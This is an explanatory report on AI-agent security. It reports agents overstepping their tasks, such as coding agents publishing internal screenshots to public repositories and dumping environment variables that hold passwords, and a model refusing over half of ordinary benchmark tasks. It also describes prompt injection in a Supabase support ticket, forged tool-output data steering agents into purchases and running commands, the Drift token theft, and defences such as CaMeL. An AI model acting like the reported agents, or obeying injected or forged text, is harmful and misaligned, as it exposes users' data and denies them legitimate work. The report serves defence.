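Security researchers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy. Someone with less authority tricks it into using its own authority on their behalf. The name comes from a 1970s incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, as Hardy recounted in *The Confused Deputy* (1988).

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write there. One customer named the file in that directory that held Tymshare's billing records. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

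The operating system had checked only whether the compiler could write to the file. In the Supabase demonstration, Postgres likewise checked only whether the service role could read the tokens and add a message. Both checks gave the correct answer, but neither tested who had chosen the target.

The classic remedy is a capability, which combines the name of a resource with permission to use it. A Tymshare customer would have given the compiler a capability for the output file instead of just its name, and could not have given it one for the billing records. This works well for a compiler because its programmer knows exactly which input determines where the output goes, but in a language model, any sentence in the context may influence any later action.

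David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. On this view, developers can make an attack less likely and less damaging, but they should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. With Cursor's service role, an attacker could read or alter anything in the database. David C suggests that a language model may be wrong for the job if a company can't accept the risk that remains after limiting those tools.

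### Why parameterised queries don't help

The standard protection against SQL injection would not have stopped this attack, which looks like SQL injection because the agent leaked the tokens by running SQL.

Parameterised queries send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so if a customer's ticket contains a command to delete every table, the database stores it as text and does not run it.

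In General Analysis's demonstration, a support page with this protection would also have stored the attacker's message safely. The text did nothing until the agent read it and wrote new SQL. Postgres ran that SQL because it came from an authorised login and contained no injected code. A company could parameterise every query in its own software and still be vulnerable, because a language model receives data and instructions in the same context.

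Programmers have known about SQL injection for nearly 30 years, but David C puts the peak of the attacks at around 2010, after many websites had come to rely on databases without protecting them. The attacks are now rare, partly because default settings have improved. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to their products. Better defaults can help here too, by giving agents narrow permissions unless a developer widens them.

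### False data without an instruction

The attack worked because the agent obeyed the customer's message. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of attack, in which the agent keeps following its user's request but mistakes an outsider's text for information from trusted software.

Most tool results mix data from several sources. In an email record, for example, the mail service fills in the sender's address, which the researchers call trusted data, and the sender writes the body, which they call untrusted data. An attacker can imitate the layout of an email record inside the body and make the model perceive a second email that appears to come from one of the user's colleagues. Ordinary software would not make this mistake because it follows exact rules about where each field ends, but a model infers the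 structure, so even an inexact imitation can mislead it.

The paper expresses the difference in symbols. Let I be the genuine instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text. The attacker can add A only to U. In an ordinary prompt injection, the model behaves as if A were part of the instructions:

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)

In agent data injection, it behaves as if A were part of the trusted data:

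LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

A defence that perfectly separated I from everything else would therefore prevent the first attack but not the second.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated the method on commercial agents. They asked three browsing agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, to summarise product reviews, and a forged page element in one review made the agents click the "Buy Now" button. In another test, the user asked Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI for a software fix recommended by a project's maintainer. All three ran a stranger's command because it was in a comment that seemed to come from the maintainer. They also accepted malicious code into a project without inspecting it, because the attacker had supplied a fake record of an inspection. The three companies acknowledged the reports.

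The researchers then measured how often six models from late 2025 accepted forged data in 157 test cases. The attacks succeeded 31% to 43% of the time when the data was in JSON, a common format for tool results, and 33% to 100% of the time when it described a web page. In a separate test, they gave an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Ordinary injected instructions succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attacks, but forged data succeeded in 49.1% of 108. Most defences helped only partly:

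| Defence | How it works | Success rate of forged data |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Checks that the agent's actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans the task before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds characters to each label that an attacker cannot predict | 28.7% |
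| Progent | Restricts tool calls according to a policy | 22.2% |

Prompt Guard flagged 326 of the 935 ordinary injections and none of the 108 forgeries. It looks for instructions to the model, but the forgeries resembled normal tool output. AlignmentCheck had a different problem, because an agent that applies "the maintainer's" fix is doing what its user asked. It referred 14 of the forgeries to a person but identified the real cause in only one, so its explanations would have misled the reviewer in the other 13.

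Random field names worked well when the attacker had to imitate a particular field. They often failed when the agent processed a whole list, such as a transaction history, because the agent still counted the fake, wrongly labeled entry in the total. Without an attack, the agent completed 83.3% of tasks with random names and 81.4% with Progent, compared with 86.5% with neither. Only the strictest version of CaMeL, which tracks where data came from, stopped every forgery, but the agent then completed just 36.5% of tasks.

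In the tests on models alone, removing the punctuation that attackers use to imitate a record reduced the attackers' success rate to 3% or less for JSON. But it also damaged web addresses and file paths, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72%.

The attacker has to know how the target agent lays out its data, which is often easy to learn because many of the tools are open source. The models tested are about a year old, and newer ones may do better. But GPT-5.2 was almost immune to the ordinary injections in this test and still accepted about half of the forgeries, so a model's resistance to hidden instructions doesn't mean it will resist forged data. If a decision depends on who sent a message, ordinary software should read the sender from the original record. The purchasing agent's software could do this before the agent accepts any change to a supplier's details.

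### Limiting what the agent's login can do

Database permissions don't depend on recognising an attack, whether it uses instructions or forged data. Read-only access would have blocked the leak in the Supabase demonstration, because the agent could not have added the tokens to the ticket. The agent might still have read the tokens and shown them to the developer. If Cursor had a tool for sending email or opening web pages, the data could have leaked that way instead.

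The safest place to enforce a read-only rule is the database itself. Anthropic's example MCP server for Postgres, since archived, was meant to allow only reading, but Datadog Security Labs found a flaw that let a caller run arbitrary SQL. In read-only mode, Supabase's MCP server runs queries as a Postgres user without permission to write, so Postgres rejects changes even if the model submits them. The mode also disables the server's other tools for making changes.

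Limiting an agent to its user's permissions, a common recommendation, would have done little here because the user was a developer who presumably had access to every table. The same limit would have prevented the leak if the user had been a support worker whose login covered only the support tables.

The developer would have done better to let the agent read only the ticket tables, since listing tickets requires no other access. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* recommends giving each tool its own credentials that can only read non-sensitive tables, though it says MCP itself probably won't require this. With such credentials, the agent could not have read the table of tokens even if it had followed every instruction in the customer's message.

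Row-level security was already on. General Analysis said that the agent bypassed it, while Supabase said that MCP does not bypass it and that the database still enforced it. Both descriptions are accurate, because Postgres applied the rules to every login they covered, but the agent used the service role, which is exempt. The protection would have worked if the agent had used a login that was subject to the rules.

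David C took from Willison and Bista the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Following that rule would have required such a login. The agent would have had only the customer's rights while it read the customer's message, so a query for the tokens would have returned nothing. But summarising tickets from 50 customers would need 50 separate readings, each with different rights.

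Separate sessions for reading and writing are more practical for that job. One session reads the tickets but cannot access other tables or write to the database. It passes on a ticket number and a category from a fixed list, such as "billing" or "delivery". Ordinary software checks these values and gives them to a second session, which can update records but never reads the customer's words. In General Analysis's scenario, the session that read the instructions would have had no access to the tokens and no way to post them.

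But separate sessions don't keep out false values. Choi and colleagues tested a version of CaMeL that kept outside text away from the model choosing the actions but did not track where each value came from. Attacks using forged data still succeeded 25% of the time.

### Approval, logs and rollback

Cursor and most other MCP clients can ask the user to approve each tool call. The developer in the demonstration had asked for a list of tickets, so requests to read a table of secret tokens or to write a message should have looked wrong. Supabase advises keeping approval on but warns that users will tire of it and that part of a request may be off the screen. Approval windows can also omit important details. In tests by Choi and colleagues, Claude in Chrome's permission request for a click did not name the button.

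Requiring approval only for writes would interrupt a developer much less, since most database work involves looking things up. In this case, it would have caught the leak at the last moment. The approval window should show the exact rows the agent is about to add.

Supabase has since added a confirmation step for SQL that it detects as destructive. This step would probably not have caught the demonstrated attack, because copying tokens into a ticket deletes nothing. Some MCP clients can also answer confirmation requests automatically, and Supabase describes the feature as a guardrail rather than a guarantee.

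With logs, the company could have seen which tokens the agent read and which ticket it copied them into, then revoked those tokens instead of guessing what the customer had seen. Logs would not have prevented the leak itself. David C suggests recording tool calls and perhaps the model's full input and output. An attacker usually needs several attempts to refine an attack, so a series of failed calls may give a warning before an attack succeeds. The logs also need protection, since a full record of this session would contain the tokens.

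Tansive's *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP* describes a defense that combines logging with permissions. Tansive's developer replayed the attack with policies that limited each role's access, and the software blocked it and recorded the attempt. The product's maker ran this test and covered only one known attack, but the result supports the argument for enforcing access limits outside the model.

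Rollback means returning a database to an earlier state. It works well when an agent has deleted orders or changed a supplier's bank details, provided someone notices before the next payment. It helps much less after a leak. The company could remove the tokens from the ticket, but the company would still have to issue new ones because the customer might already have copied them.

Even for damaged records, nobody should assume that a failed operation was undone. Apache Superset's *MCP Server Deployment & Authentication*, a guide to a data-analysis program that agents can use, warns that a write may have taken effect even though the agent's call timed out. If the agent tries again, it may make the same change twice, so a purchasing agent could order 400 air filters instead of 200.

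### Supabase's response

Supabase had already tried to make the model ignore such messages. Its MCP server wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands in the data, and its engineers tested this on weaker models, which are usually easier to mislead. They also experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. In its September 2025 response, Supabase concluded that "guardrails alone aren't enough", because these measures had reduced the risk without eliminating it.

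Supabase also argued, correctly, that the problem affects any database connected to a language model. It had first disputed the demonstration's setup, arguing that no security team would approve an agent with such access to live customer data. It then accepted that many people who build software with AI work alone, have no security team and develop directly on the live database. The demonstration's setup may therefore be normal for them.

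Its main recommendation was to connect agents to test databases or anonymised copies, and never directly to production data, meaning the data a company uses in its live service. This would have made the attack almost harmless, because the agent would have found only fake tokens. A developer designing a new feature loses little by following this advice, but it doesn't help a company that wants an agent to answer today's tickets or find out why the live website is failing.

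Supabase gave the same advice in an earlier version of its documentation, with read-only mode as a fallback for anyone who had to use real data. It now allows a connection to production when the task requires it, but recommends limiting the agent to one project, read-only access, the necessary tools and the narrowest possible query. For unattended monitoring, it recommends approving only read-only tools in advance and having the agent report recommended changes instead of making them.

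The new advice is more realistic, but it depends on developers choosing the right settings. Read-only mode is still off by default, and the agent can reach all of a developer's projects unless they select one. As Supabase had promised, developers can now limit an access token to one project and to the permissions their tools need. But those who connect through a manually created OAuth app, another way of granting access, still have to allow write access to everything.

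## Private data lost without deceiving the model: the Drift breach and oversharing agents

In General Analysis's demonstration, an agent leaked secret tokens because it obeyed a customer's message. In August 2025, someone used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat product, to copy data from companies that had connected it to their customer records. The thief did not have to corrupt any data or send the chatbot instructions. Agents have also exposed private data with no attacker involved, usually while trying to finish a task for their user.

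### What an access token is

An access token is a string of characters that lets one program use another program's data on someone's behalf. If the manufacturer wants its purchasing agent to read the company's email, an administrator logs in to the email service and approves the connection. The service then issues a token, which the agent's software attaches to each request, so the administrator doesn't have to give the agent a password. Many online services issue tokens through a standard called OAuth.

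A token can have an expiry time and a scope, which limits what its holder may do. The service may also issue a refresh token, which lets the software replace an expired access token without asking the administrator again.

Services usually accept an access token from anyone who presents it. A thief with a token doesn't need the password or the code sent to the user's phone, because the administrator already passed those checks when approving the connection.

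Agents become more useful as they connect to more systems, so their operators accumulate tokens. The purchasing agent might need one for email, one for the supplier database and one for payments. If a vendor runs similar agents for 500 companies, it has 1,500 tokens to protect, and one break-in could expose them all.

### The theft through Drift

Companies put the chatbot from Drift, which belongs to the sales software company Salesloft, on their websites to talk to visitors. They typically connect it to other systems to keep track of their dealings with people, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. One of those systems is Salesforce, where many companies store customer records.

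Salesloft hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. The dates below come from the notices on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* and from Google's account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The attacker uses Salesloft's GitHub account to download material and add a guest user |
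| By 8 August | The attacker enters Drift's cloud systems and takes customers' OAuth tokens |
| 8 to 18 August | The attacker uses the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | The attacker also reads email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 28 August | Google warns that every token stored in or connected to Drift may be compromised |
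| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift returns, with some connections still disabled |

None of these steps involved deceiving the chatbot. According to Larsen and colleagues, Salesforce had no flaw, and it answered the requests because they carried valid tokens. An ordinary program with the same connections would have been just as exposed.

The attacker took records of customers, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched them for passwords and keys to other cloud services. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the main aim was to collect these credentials. The attacker could use them to steal from other systems even after Salesforce had stopped accepting the tokens.

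Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Reports often give this figure as the number of victims, but it is not a count of confirmed thefts. Google also owns Mandiant, so its account and Salesloft's are not fully independent, but at least one victim published detailed evidence of its own.

### Three minutes at Cloudflare

The internet services company Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it. Cloudflare (2025) reconstructed the theft from its logs. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days finding out how much data it contained and how many requests Salesforce would allow. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the export job.

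The text included contact details and anything customers had typed when asking for help. Cloudflare did not ask customers for passwords or keys, but some had pasted them in. Its staff found 104 Cloudflare access tokens in the stolen text. They replaced them all and found no sign of misuse.

Salesloft revoked the connections on 20 August, which stopped further access but could not recover the data exported three days earlier. Cloudflare did not learn of the breach until 23 August, and it notified affected customers on 2 September.

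### Making a stolen token less useful

Short-lived tokens give a thief less time, but the export from Cloudflare was so quick that even a token valid for five minutes could have been enough. According to The Hacker News, the attacker had also stolen refresh tokens, which can extend access well beyond the life of an access token. A short expiry therefore helps most when the software stores refresh tokens separately, under stronger protection.

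Narrow tokens would probably have helped more. A website chatbot may need to create a record of a new enquiry, but it probably doesn't need to export every support case. A token that could only add enquiries would have been little use to someone looking for passwords. But a service has to offer permissions that narrow, and customers have to choose them even when a broader connection is easier to set up.

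A service can also check where a request comes from. Salesloft told its partners that all genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of internet addresses. The attacker's requests came from rented cloud servers and from Tor, a network that hides a user's location. A rule accepting Drift's tokens only from Drift's addresses would have blocked these requests. The attacker might then have tried to send requests from inside Drift's systems, but that would have been more difficult and perhaps easier to notice.

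Cloudflare recommends such address restrictions, along with least privilege and alerts for large exports or logins from unfamiliar places. An alert could have made a difference, since five days passed between the attacker's first login and the main export. Cloudflare now replaces the credentials for services connected to Salesforce every week. Salesloft has since shortened sessions on its internal systems, reduced privileges and improved its logging.

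### When sharing is improper

The Drift thief had no right to any of the data. Disclosures that involve no thief are harder to judge, because the agent usually has permission to read the information but may still be wrong to pass it on.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offered a way to answer this in 2004, with a theory called contextual integrity. On this view, privacy doesn't depend on whether information is secret. It depends on whether the information flows in the way people expect in the setting where they shared it. Five things describe a flow:

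- who sends the information;
- who receives it;
- whom it is about;
- what kind of information it is;
- the terms on which people share it, such as in confidence or for a particular purpose.

Suppose the manufacturer's warehouse manager emails a colleague to say that she is having surgery on Friday, so the air filters need to arrive by Thursday. The colleague forwards the message to the purchasing agent and asks it to arrange an earlier delivery. The agent writes to the supplier and explains that the warehouse manager is having surgery. Its email is accurate, and it had to read the message to learn the new date, but the supplier needed only the date. The agent has given an outsider a medical detail that the manager shared with a colleague to plan work.

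Ordinary access control checks whether the agent may open the message, but not whether a particular sentence from it belongs in an email to a supplier. The theory doesn't settle every case either, since colleagues can disagree about what is normal in their workplace, and a new technology may create information flows that nobody has clear expectations about.

### Testing whether agents share too much

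*AgentDAM*, a 2025 benchmark by Zharmagambetov, Guo and colleagues, tests this behaviour in agents that use websites. Each task gives the agent an instruction and some of the user's private information, only part of which the task requires. The agent then works on realistic copies of websites with no attacker involved, for example by writing a post or filling in a form. The test counts a leak if the agent uses a sensitive detail it didn't need.

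The researchers tested agents built on models from the GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude families and found that the agents sometimes used sensitive details unnecessarily. Instructions explaining data minimisation, the principle of using only the personal data a task requires, reduced the leaks but did not end them. The researchers also found that observing an agent at work measured privacy more realistically than asking its model questions about it. A model may identify a medical detail as sensitive when asked, but still include it when trying to reschedule a delivery.

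Those models are now old. Much of the 2026 evidence comes from material that agents have left on public websites. This evidence shows that newer agents still overshare, but not how often they do it.

### Screenshots in public view

In September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported that coding agents had published more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations. Glow, a security vendor, has a commercial interest in the problem, but it also reproduced the behaviour in a test.

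In these cases, a developer made an ordinary request, asking an agent to change how a screen looked and to show colleagues that the change worked. GitHub lets people add images to a code review through a web browser, but most coding agents work by typed commands and could not use that feature. Some agents instead put the screenshots in a public repository, a store of files that anyone can open, and gave the reviewers a link.

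One manufacturer with over 100,000 employees exposed a utility company's billing records this way, and a financial firm exposed a withdrawal screen for a named client. Developers at about a third of the affected organisations used gitshot, a small free tool that publishes screenshots. Some agents had found the tool on their own.

Within a week, more than a dozen agents at one software vendor saved the method as a "skill", a reusable set of instructions. They then uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features that were weeks or months from release. Saving the bad workaround made it persist, as a false memory can, although nobody had planted it.

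Glow tested Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Opus 5, by asking it to change the colour of a header in a private version of the game Minesweeper. The agent reasoned that reviewers could not see images stored in the private repository and that it should add only one file to the project, so it created a public repository for the screenshots. It apparently did not consider who else could see them there. This was one demonstration, and the limit on extra files may have made the agent more likely to use outside storage, so it is weak evidence of how often Opus 5 would do this.

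In terms of contextual integrity, the sender, the subject and the information were as the developer intended, but the recipients were the whole internet instead of a few colleagues.

The companies' security teams had trouble noticing the leaks because 93% of the cases involved repositories that employees had created under their own usernames. Glow therefore recommends checking the public accounts of current and former staff as well as the company's own. It also warns that many scanners read only text and would miss a customer's name in a picture. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the researchers also recommend configuring agents so that they cannot work unattended.

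A token valid only for the project's private repository would be a more dependable control. The agents could create public repositories because they were using their developers' own logins. With the restricted token, an agent could still have done the coding but would have had to tell the developer it could not attach the screenshots.

### Passwords in variables and settings files

Coding agents often work near passwords, because the software they build has to log in to databases and other services. Developers commonly keep passwords in environment variables, which are named settings that running programs can read. In *'I leaked secrets'*, Udinmwen (2026) reported in November on an agent that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review. The agent read all of the computer's environment variables instead and exposed live passwords.

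The agent needed a setting and searched the most obvious place for it. A person might have searched there too, but could have looked for one name and ignored the rest. When an agent prints every variable, all the values enter its context. If the model runs on an outside company's servers, the passwords leave the computer at that point, even if the agent never mentions them again. They may also remain in the session transcript.

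The remedy is to keep the passwords out of the agent's environment. The developer can give the agent test credentials, or have separate software hold the real password and connect to the database, so that the agent receives only the query results. Telling the agent not to read secrets is a weaker protection, because it may be unable to identify which variables contain them without reading them.

A Claude Code feature meant to reduce approval requests has also exposed secrets. When a developer tells Claude Code not to ask again about an action, it records the approval in a settings file on the developer's machine. That file can contain passwords or keys, which become public if the developer publishes the project with the file in it. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files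 in public repositories, and another 1,160 in shared settings files, the repositories' saved histories and transcripts of conversations with agents.

Some of the secrets counted here may have expired before anyone found them, but the counts still show that a company has to protect an agent's working files as well as its answers. Publishing software could exclude those files by default, which would protect developers who don't know the files exist.

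### Where a RAG system can leak

An assistant that answers questions from company documents can leak private data at several points. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviews 72 papers on privacy in RAG and sorts the leaks by where they start. These categories matter because a measure that protects one point may do nothing for another.

The knowledge base is the most obvious source of leaks. Someone may add a file without realising that it contains salaries or medical details, and the assistant may then quote them to any employee who asks a related question. An attacker who obtains the vectors that the retriever searches can also sometimes reconstruct parts of the text, even though the vectors look anonymous. The database usually stores the original passages beside the vectors, and Bodea and colleagues found no paper on protecting those passages.

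An agent can also leak private information from other users' sessions. People type such information into their questions, and a system may save those questions to improve later answers. If a personnel officer asks how to handle a named employee's illness and the system keeps the exchange in a shared memory, a colleague who later asks about the same employee may receive part of it. Removing private information from the knowledge base would not prevent this, because the exchange was never stored there.

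Logs and caches can keep an answer after the session ends. A cache saves time and money by reusing stored answers when someone asks a similar question. But a new intern may not be allowed to see an answer given to a finance director, so the cache should reuse an answer only for people with the same access rights. Logs need their own access limits and a deletion date, although deleting them too soon will make a breach harder to investigate.

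Research on remedies is at an early stage. Of the 72 papers, 56% mainly presented attacks and 36% mitigations. Only 24% discussed practical matters such as speed and cost, and very few tested a live system. The review also found little work on RAG systems that include agents, so its categories are better established than any claim about which remedy works best for those systems.

### Checking each user's rights at retrieval

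With per-user authorisation, the software retrieves only documents that the person asking may see. It applies the idea behind row-level security to document search. Each passage carries a list of the people or groups who may read it, and the retriever ignores any passage that the user could not open directly.

The retriever should check permissions before it ranks passages. Suppose it selects the five best passages and then removes four that the user isn't allowed to read. The model gets only one passage, even if the sixth and seventh were useful and permitted. The user may also infer from the short result that restricted documents on the subject exist. If the retriever excludes forbidden passages first, the model gets the five best passages that the user is allowed to read.

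The permissions have to stay current. If an employee leaves a project on Monday but the search index doesn't update its access lists until Friday, the assistant can reveal the project's files to them for four more days. A summary of ten documents should also be available only to people who may read all ten.

Bodea and colleagues ranked access control high for attention, at 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, but low for maturity, at 0.17. The maturity score is higher when papers publish code, use several datasets and discuss costs, so it measures the research on access control in RAG. It is a poor measure of access control in general, which ordinary databases have used for decades.

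This check would not have stopped most of the agents described above. The developers were allowed to see the screenshots, just as the employee in EchoLeak was allowed to open the files that Copilot could leak. Authorisation at retrieval limits what data a person can get through the agent, but not where the agent sends that data next.

### Giving the model less, and checking what it sends

Data minimisation is most effective before the model sees any data. To arrange the earlier delivery, software could pass the purchasing agent only the order number and the new date. For a payment, the model could name the supplier and ordinary software could insert the account number, so the number would never enter the model's context.

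Cloudflare's case shows the value of doing this early. Its staff wrote software to search the stolen support cases for patterns typical of access tokens. A similar scan when customers submitted their messages could have removed many of the tokens before they were stored.

Removing data can make an agent less useful, since developers can't always predict what a task will need. If software deletes all names from a set of contracts, the agent can no longer find the one signed by a particular manager. Bodea and colleagues point out that deleting details from the original documents can also make retrieval and answers worse, while deleting them later keeps the data more useful but leaves it exposed for longer. They found no experiments on how well several such measures work in sequence.

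Output checks examine what the agent is about to send. Simple pattern matching can catch a card number or an access key, but not a sentence about surgery that is out of place. A second language model can also take the recipient and purpose into account, but it will sometimes be wrong, and it adds delay. The check could be strictest for anything that goes outside the company or becomes public.

### What differential privacy protects

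Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee for people whose data contributes to a statistic. It limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the published result. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in one person's record, and let M be a procedure that calculates a result and adds some randomness. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

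The number ε sets the strength of the guarantee. With ε = 0.1, changing one person's record can make any result at most about 1.11 times as likely, so someone who sees the result learns very little about which version of the record was used. A larger ε allows more accurate results but weakens privacy.

Suppose the manufacturer wants to publish how many of its 2,000 employees took sick leave last month. One person can change the count by at most 1. A standard method adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε, which is 10 when ε = 0.1. If the true count is 212, the published figure might be 205 or 220. That is accurate enough for most purposes, and it hides whether any particular employee was ill.

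The same guarantee makes the method useless for looking up one exact record. An agent that pays a supplier needs the correct account number, and the answer has to change completely if the record changes. Differential privacy requires the answer to stay almost the same. If there are n possible numbers, no private procedure can guarantee a chance of returning the right one greater than

e^ε / (e^ε + n − 1).

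For an eight-digit number, n is 100 million. Even with ε = 1, a weaker privacy setting than in the previous example, the chance of returning the right number is about 1 in 37 million. Adding less noise would not help much, because any setting that reliably returned the right number would offer almost no privacy.

Differential privacy therefore suits an agent that reports totals or averages, and it can limit what a model memorises from its training data. To protect single records, a company has to control who can ask and where the answer goes instead. Bodea and colleagues found five papers that proposed differential privacy to protect the documents in a RAG system. Three implemented it, and none of the five considered its cost or delay.

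### When a company must report a breach

Article 4(12) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration, unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data. This covers both theft and accidents, whether or not anyone attacked or deceived a model.

This definition is wider than the everyday idea of a privacy breach because it includes alteration, so someone who corrupts a customer's record may cause a breach even if nobody sees the data. It is also narrower, because it applies only to information about identifiable people. The names and email addresses in Cloudflare's support cases are personal data, but the manufacturer's confidential price list would normally fall outside the definition.

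Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the organisation responsible for the data must notify the supervisory authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. It need not do so if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A vendor that processes data on another company's behalf must tell that company without undue delay. If the risk to people is high, Article 34 generally requires the responsible organisation to inform them too. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring notice to authorities only for high-risk breaches.

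The deadline starts only when an organization becomes aware of a breach, so it does little to speed up discovery. Cloudflare heard about the Drift theft six days after the attacker had finished. The manufacturer in Glow's report still had billing records publicly visible when Glow contacted it.

The notice should also give the approximate number of people and records affected, where possible. Cloudflare could work out what it had lost because some logs survived the attacker's attempt to remove the evidence. A company whose agent publishes files from an employee's personal account may have no such record unless it logs what the agent does on the employee's computer.

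## Separating instructions from data by design: CaMeL

Training and classifiers make a model less likely to obey a hidden instruction. CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), a design from Google DeepMind, assumes that a model will sometimes obey one anyway and uses ordinary software to limit the consequences. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

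### Two models and an interpreter

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the arrangement that CaMeL builds on. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads outside text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools and whose answers are stored in named variables. The privileged model can pass these variables to a tool without seeing what they contain.

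Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that this leaves a gap. The quarantined model can't send an email, but it may supply the address for one, so an attacker who manipulates it can redirect a document without changing any step of the plan. CaMeL therefore adds an interpreter, a conventional program that carries out the plan, records where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call.

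### Sending a report, step by step

Suppose a manager asks an agent to "send the report to the address in the meeting notes". The privileged model sees only this request and a description of the tools. It turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of the Python programming language. In simplified form:

```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the email address", notes)
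report = read_file("report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

The interpreter runs the first line and stores the notes without showing them to the privileged model. The quarantined model then reads the notes and returns an address. The program can require the answer to be formatted as an email address, so the quarantined model can't return a paragraph of instructions.

The interpreter tags each value with what CaMeL calls capabilities. These tags record the value's sources and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). The address carries a tag for the meeting notes, and anything the program derives from the address inherits that tag. Before the last line runs, the interpreter applies the policy for sending email, a small function that checks the recipient, the attachment and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

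Now suppose a supplier who attended the meeting can edit the notes and adds an instruction to send the report and the confidential price list to an outside address.

| Decision | Can the supplier's text change it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which files the agent opens | No | The privileged model chose them before anyone opened the notes |
| Whether the agent also sends the price list | No | The program has no such step, and the quarantined model has no tools |
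| Which address the agent uses | Yes | The quarantined model takes it from the notes |
| Whether the report goes to that address | Only if the policy allows it | The interpreter checks the recipient before sending |

If the policy allows the report to go only to people already entitled to read it, the interpreter stops at the last line and prompts the manager about the unfamiliar address. It would do the same for a customer's genuine new address. The tags record where an address came from but not whether it is correct, so the manager has to check that some other way.

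### How the labels combine

Tracking data like this is called information-flow control, and computer scientists have studied it since the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents. Let R(x) be the set of people who may read a piece of data x, and W(x) the set of people who could have written to it. When an agent combines x with y, the result has

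R(x, y) = R(x) ∩ R(y) and W(x, y) = W(x) ∪ W(y).

Only people who may read both pieces may read the result, but anyone who could alter either piece could have affected it. The agent may send the result to a group of people only if R(x, y) includes all of them.

The rule also prevents accidental leaks. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in his inbox. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarter's sales, and Marco, who isn't authorised to see the figures yet, has asked about them. A reply based on both emails may be read only by {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking. A filter for hidden instructions wouldn't prevent this leak, because neither email contains any.

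### AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a bank, the messaging service Slack and a travel booking service. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, list its contents:

| Environment | Ordinary user tasks | Attacker's goals | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 14 | 560 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
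| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Total | 97 | 35 | 949 |

In each combination, testers plant an instruction in data that the agent reads while doing the user's task. Software then checks separately whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker achieved their own goal.

For new models, AgentDojo is probably now more useful for measuring a defence's drawbacks than the protection it adds. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defence, which they attribute to the benchmark's attacks rather than to general immunity. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even when there was no attack, perhaps because it associated the environment with attacks.

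### Usefulness and cost

The June 2025 version of Debenedetti and colleagues' paper reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The result depends heavily on the model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) quotes these earlier CaMeL figures for comparison with its own system:

| | OpenAI o4-mini (high effort) | Google Gemini 2.5 Pro |
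|---|---|---|
| Banking tasks completed | 62.5% | 52.8% |
| Workspace tasks completed | 81.4% | 53.8% |
| Slack tasks completed | 68.6% | 48.6% |
| Travel tasks completed | 74.3% | 1.4% |
| Successful attacks | 1 of 963 | 0 of 963 |

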